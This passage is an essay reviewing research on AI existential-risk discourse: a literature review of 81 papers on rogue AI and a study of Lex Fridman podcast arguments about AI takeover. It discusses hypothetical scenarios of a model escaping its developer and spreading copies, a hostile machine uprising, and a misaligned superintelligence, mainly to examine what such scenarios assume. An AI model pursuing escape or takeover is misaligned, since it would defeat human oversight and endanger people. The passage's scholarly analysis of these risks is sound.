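There is separate evidence for the charge against scholars. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic papers on existential risk from AI and looked for unstated assumptions. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, including 45 duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110 papers, then read those in full and kept 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper.

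Many of the papers compare AI with people, often as a rival that has to beat them at chess, at Go or in an exam. A considerable proportion also link loss of control to consciousness, self-awareness or similar mental states. One paper predicts that AI will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Another divides the future into the periods before and after machines become self-conscious. This is close to the plot of *Terminator 2*, but the Future of Life Institute was right that AI can be dangerous without being conscious.

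Bareis and colleagues are less convincing when they treat every comparison with people as a similar mistake. Leonard Dung, a philosopher in their sample, writes that dangerous systems would presumably have to surpass people in areas such as planning, persuasion and hacking. He compares these systems with people because people would have to stop them.

Some papers also predict a sudden change. One suggests that human-level AI might be only a "momentary flash" before something far more capable. Bareis and colleagues think this story makes readers feel they have very little time to act, although the papers differ on which warning signs to look for. Other papers in the sample question whether the change would be sudden. Thorstad, for example, argues that progress would run into bottlenecks and physical limits.

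Numerical forecasts are very common. Several papers cite a survey in which experts on average gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make guesses look like measurements and turn authors into "experts". This is a fair warning about numbers produced without a method. But a probability can express uncertainty, which Yudkowsky complained that stories can't do. A forecast of a 50% chance by 2061 is also more informative than a statement that human-level AI "may" arrive this century.

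Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, money, companies or governments that any powerful AI would depend on. One exception is Thorstad, who considers how hard it is to keep making smaller and denser transistors. Another paper, like Chiang, compares runaway AI to a market economy that already manipulates people for profit. In most of the others, AI becomes more capable by itself. These writers assume, usually without saying so, that the machine either doesn't need people or will always get what it needs from them.

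### From the worst outcome to its conditions

Bareis and colleagues want researchers to pay less attention to the worst thing AI could do and more to the conditions that would have to hold for it to happen. Suppose a paper claims that a model could escape from its developer and spread across the world. A reader taking this approach would ask how many chips one copy needs, who owns that many, who pays for the electricity and who could disconnect the chips. The reader would also ask whether the paper's author gains from the alarm.

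These questions are useful, and answering them can make a danger look more or less serious. A copy that needs a whole data centre can run in few places, which makes it easier to find. If later models run on ordinary office computers, their copies will be harder to find. Researchers can study both the conditions for a disaster and the disaster itself, since they need some idea of the outcome to know which conditions matter.

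Bareis and colleagues go further and call the futures in these papers "wishful worries" rather than plausible developments that policymakers must treat as a priority, but their evidence doesn't support this. If 81 papers fail to explain where a dangerous machine would get its chips, the papers' arguments are incomplete, but that doesn't show the machine couldn't get chips.

The review also covers only part of the debate. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected these to meet a high standard, and they acknowledge that the databases miss some publications and views. Much of the argument about AI risk is in books, reports and forum posts, including those by Bostrom, Drexler, Christiano and Critch. The accounts of gradual loss of control, which are largely about wages, companies and governments, mostly appeared outside these journals or after the search. Someone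 who read only the 81 papers would therefore overestimate how much researchers of AI risk ignore institutions.

The review has two further limits. Bareis and colleagues describe the patterns with phrases such as "a considerable proportion" and "almost no contribution" instead of counting papers, so a later review can't easily measure whether the field has improved. They also don't trace where the assumptions came from, so the review shows that some scholars share assumptions with the films, but not that they got them from the films. Turing compared machines with people in 1950, long before Skynet, and many philosophers would have written about machine consciousness even if there had been no films about robots.

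### How often podcast guests predict an uprising

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) examines a part of the debate that the review left out, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. The study used language models to break each guest's argument into a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. The latest version contains 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk, and groups the chains by the mechanism they describe.

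A hostile uprising, in which machines turn on their makers as in *The Terminator* or *Frankenstein*, appeared in only four chains of argument, from four guests, or about 4% of the pessimistic arguments. The most common mechanism was a superintelligence whose goals are incompatible with human survival, with 14 chains from 12 guests. Eleven chains were about technology advancing faster than people's ability to control it, and seven were about a few organisations or states using AI to dominate everyone else.

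The film's plot is therefore rare among these speakers, but the two most common mechanisms resemble it to different degrees. The misaligned superintelligence lacks Skynet's hatred, but there is still a contest between people and a more capable machine. In the accounts of technology advancing too fast, the danger can come from accidents, reckless use or deliberate abuse, and no machine has to oppose anyone.

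The podcast also gives some support to Bareis and colleagues. Only a handful of chains, mainly from optimists, depend on physical limits, such as the years it takes to build computing centres or a machine's need for human infrastructure. Guests talked for two or three hours, so they had time to mention such limits.

Truong and colleagues then compared 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments to find where each pair first conflicted. The conflict began with a belief about cause and effect in about 40% of pairs, a forecast in 26% and an established fact in 19%. One recurring dispute was whether engineers can design AI to behave safely, as LeCun argues, or whether dangerous behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues. A film can't settle this kind of question, although experiments can sometimes help.

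One interviewer chose the guests, so they don't represent the public or even AI researchers. In the study's first version, about 88% were men. Some may also have avoided mentioning *The Terminator* because they feared sounding foolish, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. Guests from the arts and media were more likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions. This is consistent with fiction influencing them, but they might also worry more because AI can imitate their work.

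Five optimistic guests made the argument about evolution that LeCun and Zador had made in 2019. It is a good reply to the four guests who predicted a hostile uprising, but not to the 12 who feared a misaligned superintelligence.
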